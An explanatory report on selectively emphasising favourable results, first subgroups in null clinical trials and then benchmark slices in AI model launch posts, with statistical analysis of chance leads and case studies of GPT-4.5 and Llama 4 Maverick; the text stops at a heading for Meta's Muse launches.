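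Patients on clomethiazole did about equally well in both trials (40.8% and 42%), but placebo patients did much better in the second trial (46%) than in the first (29.8%). The original subgroup may have looked favourable largely because its placebo patients did badly by chance, although the two trials may also have enrolled different kinds of patients.

A favourable subgroup can fail to hold up even when it has good supporting evidence, as happened with glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The ENOS investigators had chosen time to treatment as a subgroup in advance, and animal studies, a small ambulance trial and a pooled analysis of five trials all favoured early treatment. Yet in RIGHT-2, where ambulance crews gave the drug, the odds of a poor outcome were 25% higher among treated patients, though this could have been chance (P = 0.083). The early subgroup in ENOS had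 contained only about 270 patients, or 7% of the trial.

Bath and colleagues chose these five pairs as examples and did not search systematically, so five failures out of five is not an estimate of how often such trials fail. They also say they know of no success among individual stroke trials. But most large trials of acute stroke treatments are null, whether or not a subgroup inspired them. The five failures may reflect how hard stroke is to treat as much as the weakness of subgroup evidence.

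The same thing happened with motesanib, a lung cancer drug tested in the MONET1 trial. *Phase III study (MONET1) of motesanib plus carboplatin/paclitaxel* (Scagliotti, 2014) reported an apparent benefit in a preplanned analysis of the trial's Asian patients. This led to a new trial, MONET-A, with 401 East Asian patients. According to The ASCO Post, the drug did not significantly delay the growth of their cancers, and severe side effects were more common with it. In MDedge's *Motesanib flops again in lung cancer*, the investigators acknowledge that their results agree with those of MONET1 as a whole, not with those of its Asian subgroup.

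Wallach and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, examined 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of 64 trials, which were not limited to null trials. Only 46 of the claims (39%) were supported by a significant interaction test. Thirteen of those 46 came from prespecified subgroups, and just one was adjusted for multiple testing.

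Later trials or pooled analyses had tried to confirm only five of the 46 claims, and confirmed none. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 50%. Some attempts may also have been too small to detect a real subgroup difference, since interaction tests have so little power. But the pooled analyses all found smaller effects than the original trials, which would be expected if the original estimates were exaggerated. Doctors had no independent evidence for or against the other 41 claims.

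### When a subgroup deserves a new trial

Some treatments do help only some patients. Rothwell (2005), in *Treating Individuals 2*, quotes the physician A. R. Feinstein, who accepted the statisticians' case against subgroups found by dredging through data but thought a subgroup "respectable and worthwhile" when researchers establish it in advance from knowledge of the disease. Peto is generally sceptical, but gives somewhat more weight to a single prespecified subgroup with a predicted direction. For instance, researchers had good reason to expect that clot-dissolving drugs would work better the sooner patients received them after a heart attack.

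Peto also advised that doctors can often assume a treatment reduces risk by roughly the same proportion in everyone, so patients at high risk gain most. A drug that cuts deaths by a fifth saves eight lives per hundred patients if 40% would otherwise die, but only one if 5% would. This identifies the patients with most to gain without any subgroup analysis, but it is less useful after a null result because it requires an overall benefit to start from.

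A favourable subgroup in a null trial can still be a good reason to run another trial. *Level of evidence for promising subgroup findings in a negative trial* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and Roes, 2013) used simulations to compare claims based on one trial with claims replicated in a new trial. Relying on one trial greatly increased the risk of a false positive, especially in small subgroups. Requiring replication brought the risk back near its intended level. A P value below 0.001 in the subgroup would be stronger evidence, but this is unlikely when the trial as a whole is null.

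The surgery trials show how a follow-up can leave a subgroup finding unresolved. In STICH, surgery appeared to cut the odds of a poor outcome by 31% in patients with bleeding near the surface of the brain. In STICH II, the reduction was 14% and not significant. Combining these patients from both trials gives a borderline significant reduction of 22%, but this is probably too high because it includes the subgroup result that prompted the second trial. A later trial, ENRICH, used a less invasive technique and also found a benefit for bleeding in the outer parts of the brain, but not for deeper bleeding. Surgery may well help the patients identified in STICH, but by less than it first seemed.

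Subgroup findings drawn from several trials have proved more reliable in at least one case. A pooled analysis of alteplase trials suggested that the drug still worked when given between three and four and a half hours after a stroke. Researchers tested this in a new trial, ECASS III, and found a benefit.

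## What would count as the same practice in an AI model report?

An AI developer does what the drug company did with its patients under 60 when four things are true:

1. The developer had an overall result for its model, or had declared an aim.
2. That result disappointed against a stated comparison.
3. The report gives a favourable slice more prominence than the overall result.
4. The developer chose the slice after seeing the results, or nothing shows that it chose earlier.

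Parts 1 to 3 adapt Boutron and colleagues' definition of spin in trials, replacing a null primary outcome with a disappointing overall result. Part 4 is added because a developer that promised a better legal model and then leads with its law score has kept to its plan, whatever its overall score.

### The evidence for each part

For part 1, the overall result can be the total score that a benchmark's makers define, or an average the developer used for its earlier models. A declared aim can come from an earlier announcement or a safety policy. An average that a critic assembles after the launch does not count, because a critic who can choose the benchmarks and weights can make almost any model look disappointing.

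The comparison in part 2 must be one the developer stated, such as its previous model, a named competitor or a target. Journalists' expectations do not count. A result disappoints if it falls short of the comparison or beats it by no more than chance could easily produce. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score may be the desired result, in which case the direction is reversed.

Prominence (part 3) depends on where a result appears, so Khan and colleagues checked each part of a trial report separately for spin. A launch post has a headline, an opening paragraph, a first chart, and then tables and footnotes. A slice in the headline is more prominent than an overall score in a footnote or one given only in the system card.

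Part 4 is the hardest for an outsider to settle. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for testing classification methods, includes a demonstration in which a deliberately worthless method beats the standard one on all twenty hand-picked datasets. Many real papers also report only some of the archive's datasets, and an outsider has essentially no way to know whether those datasets were chosen before or after the results were computed.

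A dated plan solves this problem. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, a study of how benchmark scores move together, fixed four hypotheses and their numerical thresholds before capturing the data. One hypothesis required a certain figure to fall by at least 15 percentage points. The figure fell by 14.9, and Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed, although counting each underlying model only once would have given a fall of 24.1. A developer could also point to weaker evidence, such as an earlier statement that it was building the model for lawyers, or a run of previous launches that all led with law.

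Where there is no such evidence, part 4 counts against the developer. This is harsh, since a developer may publish no plan without meaning to hide anything, but the alternative would be to clear every developer that keeps its plans private. A case that satisfies part 4 only by default is weaker than one where documents show a late choice, and whoever gives the verdict should say so.

The invented launch with the law score shows how the grades work.

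| Grade | Rule | Version of the invented launch |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | All four parts hold | The overall score slips from 71.2% to 71.0%, law leads the post, and no earlier plan mentions law |
| Partial match | Parts 1 and 2 hold, with only one of parts 3 and 4 | The same, but the developer had announced months earlier that it would judge the model on law |
| No match | Part 1 or 2 fails, or parts 3 and 4 both fail | The overall score rises to 78% |
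| Cannot tell | Evidence on part 1, 2 or 3 is missing | The developer publishes the law score and nothing else |

Even a full match does not prove that the weak overall score caused the choice of headline. The best evidence of cause would be a pattern across several launches by one developer. If the developer led with the overall score whenever that score rose, and with a slice whenever it didn't, disappointing results would be the likely reason for leading with a slice. Sun and colleagues used the same logic when they compared null trials with successful ones.

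### Where the comparison with trials strains

Developers rarely name a primary outcome when they launch a model, so Part 1 often uses a substitute, and many cases will end as "cannot tell". Slices are common, though. The coding records for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, list 363 entries with separate scores for parts of the task and 91 without.

No one randomises models, and the developer controls the test conditions. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at two computing settings. With more computing, the model's science score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. A new model's score on a slice can therefore improve because the model ran with more computing.

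A developer can also create something close to an outcome-defined subgroup by reporting results on a set of questions that its old model got wrong. The old model scores zero on those questions by construction, so a new model of equal ability must look better.

Repeating a benchmark test is much easier than repeating a clinical trial, because doctors cannot undo a treatment and give it again to the same patient. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance in a benchmark score. A model may answer the same question differently on another run, and a different set of questions might have suited it better. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation between answers, which is usually the larger of the two, but checking whether the original questions happened to favour the model requires new questions. Easy repetition lets outsiders check a suspicious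 slice, but it also lets a developer run a benchmark five times and publish the best run.

Finally, a launch post is an advertisement, and readers don't expect it to open with the product's average performance. The law also requires less than a trial journal does. In a final order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, the US Federal Trade Commission required that the company's claims about such a tool's effectiveness not be misleading and that it have competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. A company can meet that standard and still choose which true claim to put first. A favourable slice at the top of a launch post is therefore weaker evidence of salvaging than the same slice at the top of a system card, which readers take for a technical account.

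### How big a lead can chance produce?

Suppose an old and a new model are equally good, and each would answer 70% of questions correctly in every domain over the long run. A benchmark tests them on ten domains of 100 questions each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ questions as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is 4.6 percentage points here. If chance affects the two models separately, the standard error of the difference between them in one domain is

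$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.065 ,$$

or 6.5 points. Over all 1,000 questions it is only 2 points.

The best of ten results is on average about one and a half standard errors too high, as with the ten regions of the invented drug trial, so the new model's best domain will typically show a lead of about 10 points. A lead of about 13 points in a domain named beforehand would pass a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The chance that at least one of the ten domains passes is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%.

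Favourable slices are almost as easy to find when the overall score is disappointing. If the new model trails by 2 points overall by chance, its best domain still leads by about 8 points on average, because the bad luck lowers all ten domain differences without narrowing the spread between them.

Software can correct for the search. *evalci* (2026), a programming library for comparing language models, adjusts for every pair of models and every benchmark subset in the analysis, including those a user might prefer to leave out. Under its stricter method, the best of the ten domains would need a lead of about 18 points instead of about 13.

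All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption because they include many questions about one passage, so a model that misreads the passage loses several marks together. On one such test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the simple formula gives, which would make leads due to chance correspondingly larger.

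The calculation also assumes that chance affects each of the ten domains independently, which is often untrue of results split by language. One benchmark that Miller discusses translates 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages, and a model that does well on the problems in German will probably do well on them in French. The best language then stands out less from the rest, and the overall score is less certain than it would be with 2,500 independent questions.

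The most important assumption is that chance affects the two models separately, which is wrong when both answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and part of the luck cancels. In Miller's formula, with *r* as the correlation between the two models' marks on individual questions,

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B} .$$

If *r* is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 6.5 points to 4.6, the same as for a single score. Wang measured more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that this equality is a good rule of thumb on many benchmarks. With the smaller standard error, the best domain's typical chance lead drops from 10 points to 7, and a lead of 9 points is enough to pass the test. But the 22% does not change, because chance leads and the lead needed for significance shrink by the same proportion.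 Using the same questions for both models makes a real difference easier to detect, but it does not protect against picking the luckiest domain.

### Do AI abilities really differ by domain?

A defender of the law headline would object that real models, unlike the two in this example, are not equally good at everything. Developers choose what to train their models on, and a developer that spends months on legal material should expect a higher law score. A heart drug seldom has a comparable reason to work only below the age of 60. A favourable slice should therefore reflect a real difference more often than a favourable trial subgroup does.

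A model's lead in its best domain is more likely to be real when the gap between the models varies more across domains. Suppose the real gap between two models averages zero across domains, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both models answered the same 100 questions per domain, the best domain would show a lead of about 10 points, nearly 6 of them real. If the real gap were zero in every domain, the best domain would still show a lead of 7 points, all due to chance.

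Models that score well on one benchmark mostly score well on the others, which counts against the objection. Zhu analysed 96 configurations of models (one model can appear at several reasoning settings) with results on all 12 of a leaderboard's main benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. One weighted combination of the 12 scores accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar share, 75%, for ten benchmarks and 156 models. However, both studies took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the second is not independent confirmation.

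The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks in its collection of results. The correlation was only slightly higher between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics (0.79), than between those in different categories (0.68).

Some of this agreement comes from differences in release date. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so a sample that spans several years produces high correlations. Zhu extracted three underlying factors from the scores, and the largest accounted for 74.5% of their combined variation. That share fell to 59.6% after Zhu removed the trend over time, although the uncertainty range for the drop includes zero. Launch posts usually compare models of similar age, so this trend matters less for them.

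Even when benchmark scores are highly correlated, models can also differ considerably on individual benchmarks. If scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15 points and the correlation is 0.79, two models of equal general ability could typically differ by about 10 points on a given benchmark, including differences due to chance. Epoch AI notes that current models differ on some benchmarks that correlate strongly with the rest, including FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

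The gaps follow recognisable patterns. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used it to predict scores on 38 benchmarks. The predictions were good on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one involving images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that general capability accounts for about half the variation in scores. It also found a smaller, only borderline significant pattern of strength in tasks that require a model to take many actions and weakness in vision and mathematics. The models that fit this pattern best were all Claude models, and the pattern matches what is publicly known about Anthropic's priorities.

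Amin's comparison of coding with graduate-level science shows roughly how large these differences are. Across 34 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.72, but a science score predicted from a coding score could be wrong by 16 points in either direction. Anthropic's models averaged about 7 points below the trend in science, and Google's averaged 5.5 points above it. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves, and several companies contributed only one model, so the differences between companies are rough estimates.

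Specialisation may also be increasing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one general factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, and 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. But the later figure comes from four models, too few to establish a trend.

The case for real differences is weaker when the slices are subjects within one exam. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 29 models several hundred questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark with eight subject areas. If chemistry and the humanities drew on separate abilities, patterns in the models' right and wrong answers should follow the subject labels. The labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main response patterns, against an average of 3.1% in simulated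 data with only one ability. The check was fairly sensitive, since it detected separate abilities in 79% of simulations even when they had a correlation of 0.8.

In the rankings, however, the median correlation between models' scores in two subjects was 0.43, whereas a single ability plus chance would have produced about 0.68. Small real differences between subjects therefore probably exist, but Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores do not support claims about distinct abilities. Some of those scores are based on very few questions, with 18 in engineering and 22 in chemistry.

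The objection is therefore strongest for broad contrasts, such as coding versus vision, when the developer has trained for one of the two and the lead appears on several benchmarks. A lead in a single exam subject deserves more suspicion, especially if nobody predicted it.

### A true slice can still mislead

A favourable slice is true if the model would keep its lead on new questions from the same domain. It is representative if readers can infer from the lead roughly how the model compares across everything the headline implies. Real differences between domains make a favourable slice more likely to be true but less representative. If a model's abilities in different domains were closely correlated, a result in one domain far above the overall result would probably be a fluke. If they aren't, the lead may be genuine, but readers can infer little from it about the other domains.

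The improvement in the law score in the invented launch is probably real. The score rose by 12 points on 200 questions, which is more than three and a half standard errors by Wang's rule and would remain significant after a correction for ten subjects. But the new model did worse in the other nine subjects combined, so the launch's headline would be useful to a law firm but would mislead a hospital that took it as a sign of general progress.

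The same thing happens with real data. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard prediction methods on 66 datasets, and gradient boosting did better on average than logistic regression. A reporter could make logistic regression appear better, without falsifying any results, by submitting only the five datasets most favourable to it.

An overall score can also be unrepresentative if a model does very well in some domains and very badly in others. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes publishing, next to the overall accuracy, a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's parts. Zhu's results also favour publishing separate scores. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests of work-like tasks, and using three factors raised this to 81%, although with some prediction methods the three factors had no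 advantage. Separate scores are useful to buyers, provided the report does not imply that one of them represents overall performance.

Workado promoted its detector as "98 percent" accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, and Workado had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic text. Even if the 98% figure had been accurate for academic text, it would have been almost useless to someone checking blog posts. But the case would count as salvaging only if Workado had seen a poor general result before choosing the 98% claim.

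## Which benchmark results do AI developers choose to show?

AI developers differ widely in the benchmarks they put in their launch posts, and readers seldom learn how a model did on the tests a post omits. It is much less clear whether developers choose benchmarks that flatter their models. The one study that tested this statistically found a small gap in the expected direction, which chance could explain.

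### The benchmarks in launch posts

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. It counts the benchmarks named in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, seven Western and four Chinese. The developers named at least one benchmark in 112 of these releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

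Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. Someone comparing two new models from their launch posts may find few tests in common.

These percentages make launch posts sound more idiosyncratic than they are, because they count each benchmark once, however often developers used it. The frequencies that Baack and colleagues give can also be turned into a count of mentions:

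| Releases that named the benchmark | Benchmarks | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 29 | 87 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 or more | 49 | at least 294 |

At most 89 of the 680 mentions (13%) were of benchmarks that appeared only once. The rest, at least 87%, were of benchmarks that the same developer or a competitor also named in another launch.

Some of the one-off benchmarks also have a harmless explanation. Of the 231, 28.1% came out during 2025 and had little time to spread. The study also counts systems that generate images, audio or video as models, and a coding test doesn't apply to a video generator.

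Developers also choose how to label a test. The makers of LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark, describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of releases presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has used several labels, including "text". Readers may rely on the label to judge which ability has improved, so a developer with a good LiveCodeBench score and poor results on other reasoning tests could present the score as progress in reasoning. Baack and colleagues did not test whether developers changed labels in response to scores.

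AI developers had wholly or partly built 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone had built 10. A developer that builds a benchmark chooses the questions as well as which scores to show, although it may also be the only organisation with a reason to build a test of some new ability.

The count covers a single year, so it cannot show whether developers have become more selective. It also leaves out system cards, where a developer may report tests that its launch post omits. None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety, for instance, which developers usually cover in system cards. If a benchmark is missing from this dataset, the developer may therefore have disclosed it less prominently rather than hidden it.

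### Can readers check the scores elsewhere?

Readers could avoid relying on a developer's selection if other people published results for the same models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. However, only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark.

The single party in that 98.2% is usually a leaderboard or an outside research group. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the combinations involving agentic benchmarks (tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps) and for 0.8% of those involving safety. The 98.2% therefore shows how rarely a second party checks a score, but it doesn't measure how selectively developers report.

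In 94 of the 181 groups where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since the threshold was the same however few questions a test had. Others probably come from different test settings, but readers can seldom check this because 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers or its "temperature", which controls how random they are.

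For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. The collection relies partly on automatic converters and scraped leaderboards, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentioned in a footnote. Without the settings, an outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer published its best run or let the model write longer answers.

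The scores that developers publish seem accurate, at least on one well-known test. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Epoch AI compared published scores with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest excess, with a published score of 69.8% against Epoch AI's 67%. Since Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of two to three points, the comparison could have missed inflation of a few points.

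However, published scores can be accurate no matter how selectively developers report them, as the law score was in the invented launch. Mistral had not published a GPQA Diamond score for the model in Epoch AI's comparison, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure, which Mistral had endorsed. A study of selection needs to explain such omissions, and checking published scores does not reveal them.

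### Private testing on a public leaderboard

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and its ranking has greatly influenced the press and the industry. Developers could enter unreleased versions under anonymous labels, and the scores of versions they never released stayed private. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

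Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality for the same reason that reporting the best of ten regions exaggerated the invented heart drug's effect. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also tested the effect on the real site with models from Cohere, an AI company where several of them work. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

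Arena, which runs the leaderboard, published a reply disputing much of this. It pointed out that the simulated gains depended on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It expected this gain to disappear as new users voted. It also wrote that any developer could test several versions, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped.

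The overlap doesn't help Arena's case much. A 17-point difference between identical models is certainly luck, but a developer would exploit that luck by publishing the higher score. The point about new votes is stronger, because they come after the selection and so don't share its bias, like a follow-up trial in a favourable subgroup. But if the old votes stay in the score, an equal number of new ones would only halve the exaggeration.

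Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. When the versions really differ, as the two scoring 1059 and 1097 probably did, part of the gain in score is real and users get a better product. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release.

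Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of the hidden versions, so they could not show how much Meta or Google had gained. Some of them also have an interest in the outcome, because they are affiliated with Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In any case, private testing differs from emphasising a favourable part of the results, because the developer chooses which version of the model to present and still publishes an overall score.

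### Do models do better on the tests that developers report?

If developers mainly reported flattering benchmarks, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on the ones they leave out. Ho and colleagues checked this with their single-number measure of capability. They counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, they kept only those created in 2024 or later, which left nine reported and ten unreported.

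The researchers estimated each model's capability twice, once from each set of benchmarks. To put the two estimates on a common scale, they included one benchmark in both sets, and they repeated the analysis with each benchmark in that role. On average, the estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the pace the study measured.

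Ho and colleagues tested whether chance could produce such a gap by dividing the benchmarks into two sets at random, 100 times for each choice of linking benchmark. Random divisions often produced gaps as large as the real one. The P values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the study found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for certain benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

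With only 19 benchmarks, the test could reliably detect only a large effect. An average P value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 units implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.15. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap would need to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress. The test would very probably have detected an advantage worth a full year, but it could easily have missed one worth three or four months.

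The study's definition of a reported benchmark also makes salvaging harder to detect. A benchmark counts as reported permanently once one developer has published one score on it. Suppose a developer highlights a test in spring and drops it in autumn because its new model did badly. The test still counts as reported, so if an outside group runs the new model on it, the bad score lowers the model's estimated capability on reported tests and makes the gap smaller. This behaviour could therefore go undetected even with far more data. The study also averages over all models, which would dilute the effect of any one company's habits.

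A significant gap would not have proved strategic reporting either. Developers train their models for work that customers pay for, such as coding, so they naturally report tests of that work. One of the unreported benchmarks on the study's list is based on the computer game Factorio, which few customers need a model to play. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors. Its parent company is one of the developers that would have looked bad if the study had found a significant gap.

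### Innocent reasons to leave out a result

Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared Indian models with the world's leading ones in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, but some scores were missing. They list four possible reasons for a missing score: the developer never ran the test, ran it without publishing the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant to the model. They could not tell from the public record which applied.

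Developers often have a good reason to drop a saturated benchmark, one on which all the leading models score close to the maximum, because it shows little about which model is better. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best score rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). Agarwal and Jain found no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, older tests of knowledge and mathematics, for any of the four leading models they compared. A developer that leaves MMLU out of a launch post today is probably not hiding anything.

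*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) seems to offer little support for this explanation. It found that saturated benchmarks appeared less often in recent reports than active ones, but it defined active benchmarks as those that remained in recent reports, which more or less guaranteed the difference.

Reporting a saturated test can also make a model look stronger than it is. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which looks like a leading model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 11.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. Sarvam AI published both of Sarvam-105B's scores, so readers can see how far behind the model is.

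Faulty questions are another legitimate reason to drop a benchmark, but developers don't always drop benchmarks that have them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of the exam in 2025 launch posts came after this criticism. If a developer blames a missing score on errors in the test, readers can check whether the same launch post includes other tests with known errors.

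Cost also matters, especially to small companies, because some tests need many hours of computing for each model or experts to grade the answers. For chemical and biological risks, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may leave out sample questions because publishing them could reveal sensitive information. This security concern is a stronger reason to leave out details than to leave out a score.

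### Linking omissions to disappointing results

None of these studies recorded a disappointing overall result, so none can show that a developer salvaged one. Baack and colleagues counted the tests that developers named, but we can't tell from that count how a model did on the others. Launch posts also vary so much in the benchmarks they include that a missing one is weak evidence of a bad score. Even AIME 2025 was absent from more than half of the releases. Stronger evidence would be a developer highlighting a test in several consecutive launches, then dropping it while models still had plenty of room to improve.

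Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing each developer's successive launch posts. For every unsaturated benchmark in the earlier post, they would record whether the later post kept it and get the new model's score from an outside tester. If new models improved less on the dropped benchmarks than on the kept ones, developers would appear to be selecting by result. To detect salvaging in particular, researchers would also need to check whether this difference was larger when the overall result was weak.

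The developer's usual average could serve as a measure of the overall result or, failing that, the tests that several companies share. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compiled a list of shared tests to look for faulty questions. It took the benchmarks in the headline tables of five release reports and kept those that at least two developers had used, on the grounds that a test several companies chose independently was unlikely to be a one-off choice.

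The dataset published by Baack and colleagues already records which tests developers kept and dropped during 2025. Scores from outside testers on the dropped tests would be harder to collect, because these testers also lose interest in a benchmark once developers stop using it.

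## Have developers stressed favourable slices after a weak overall result?

None of the six launches graded below fully matches salvaging. In three of them, the known comparisons don't show a disappointing result. In the other three, the results are mixed or incomplete, and no developer named one overall result that could settle the question.

A verdict is sometimes possible without an overall result. If a new model beats its rival on every benchmark the developer reported, it also beats the rival on any weighted average of those benchmarks, so part 2 of the test isn't met. The choice of weights matters only when the new model does better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

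### GPT-4.5

OpenAI was selling two kinds of model when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models such as o3-mini worked through a problem before answering, which helped in mathematics and science. GPT-4.5 answered immediately, and OpenAI had improved it mainly by making the model larger and training it on more data.

In the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the first chart showed results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right, compared with 38.2% for its predecessor GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. OpenAI then reported that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, and showed the model comforting someone who had failed a test. The standard academic benchmarks came in an appendix, after the conclusion:

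| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (images and text) | 74.4% | 69.1% | not given |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-4o, on every test, so it did not disappoint in that comparison. But OpenAI also described it as "a more general-purpose, innately smarter model" than the reasoning models o3-mini and o1, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. On the five tests in the appendix with scores for both GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, GPT-4.5 averages 52.8% and o3-mini 64.0%. Replacing AIME with SimpleQA puts GPT-4.5 ahead, 57.9% to 49.5%. Because swapping one test can reverse the result, the four-part test excludes averages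 that critics assemble after a launch, and the grade for GPT-4.5 is "cannot tell".

The favourable results were clearly more prominent than the unfavourable ones, so part 3 holds. OpenAI said that the tests in the appendix covered tasks associated with reasoning and that academic benchmarks do not always reflect real-world usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* adds that the company designed the model to be more general-purpose than its reasoning models, which focused on science and mathematics. OpenAI gave both explanations at launch, when it already had the scores, so they are not evidence that it had planned the emphasis earlier. Part 4 therefore holds, but only because such evidence is missing.

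OpenAI did acknowledge the weakness, though. On launch day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4.5 "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks", according to Fortune (2025). 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI called it a research preview and not a frontier model. Neither OpenAI nor Meta opened any of the six launches with a decline, and Altman's warning came closest to doing so.

### Llama 4 Maverick

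Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. An experimental version, different from the one Meta released, had earned the score.

Like the private testing that Singh and colleagues investigated, this involved choosing between versions of the model, not between slices. A drug company would do something similar if it tested several formulas, then advertised the survival rate from one while selling another.

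Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results (quoted in Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). Meta had denied reports that it inflated the scores with an internal version (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

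LeCun's remark is the only insider testimony in these six cases that scores determined what a developer published. But it doesn't establish part 2, because we can't tell from it how any single version did across all the tests or which rival it fell short of. The grade is again "cannot tell". The practice LeCun described is worse than salvaging, because a favourable slice at least describes the product on offer.

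### Meta's three Muse launches

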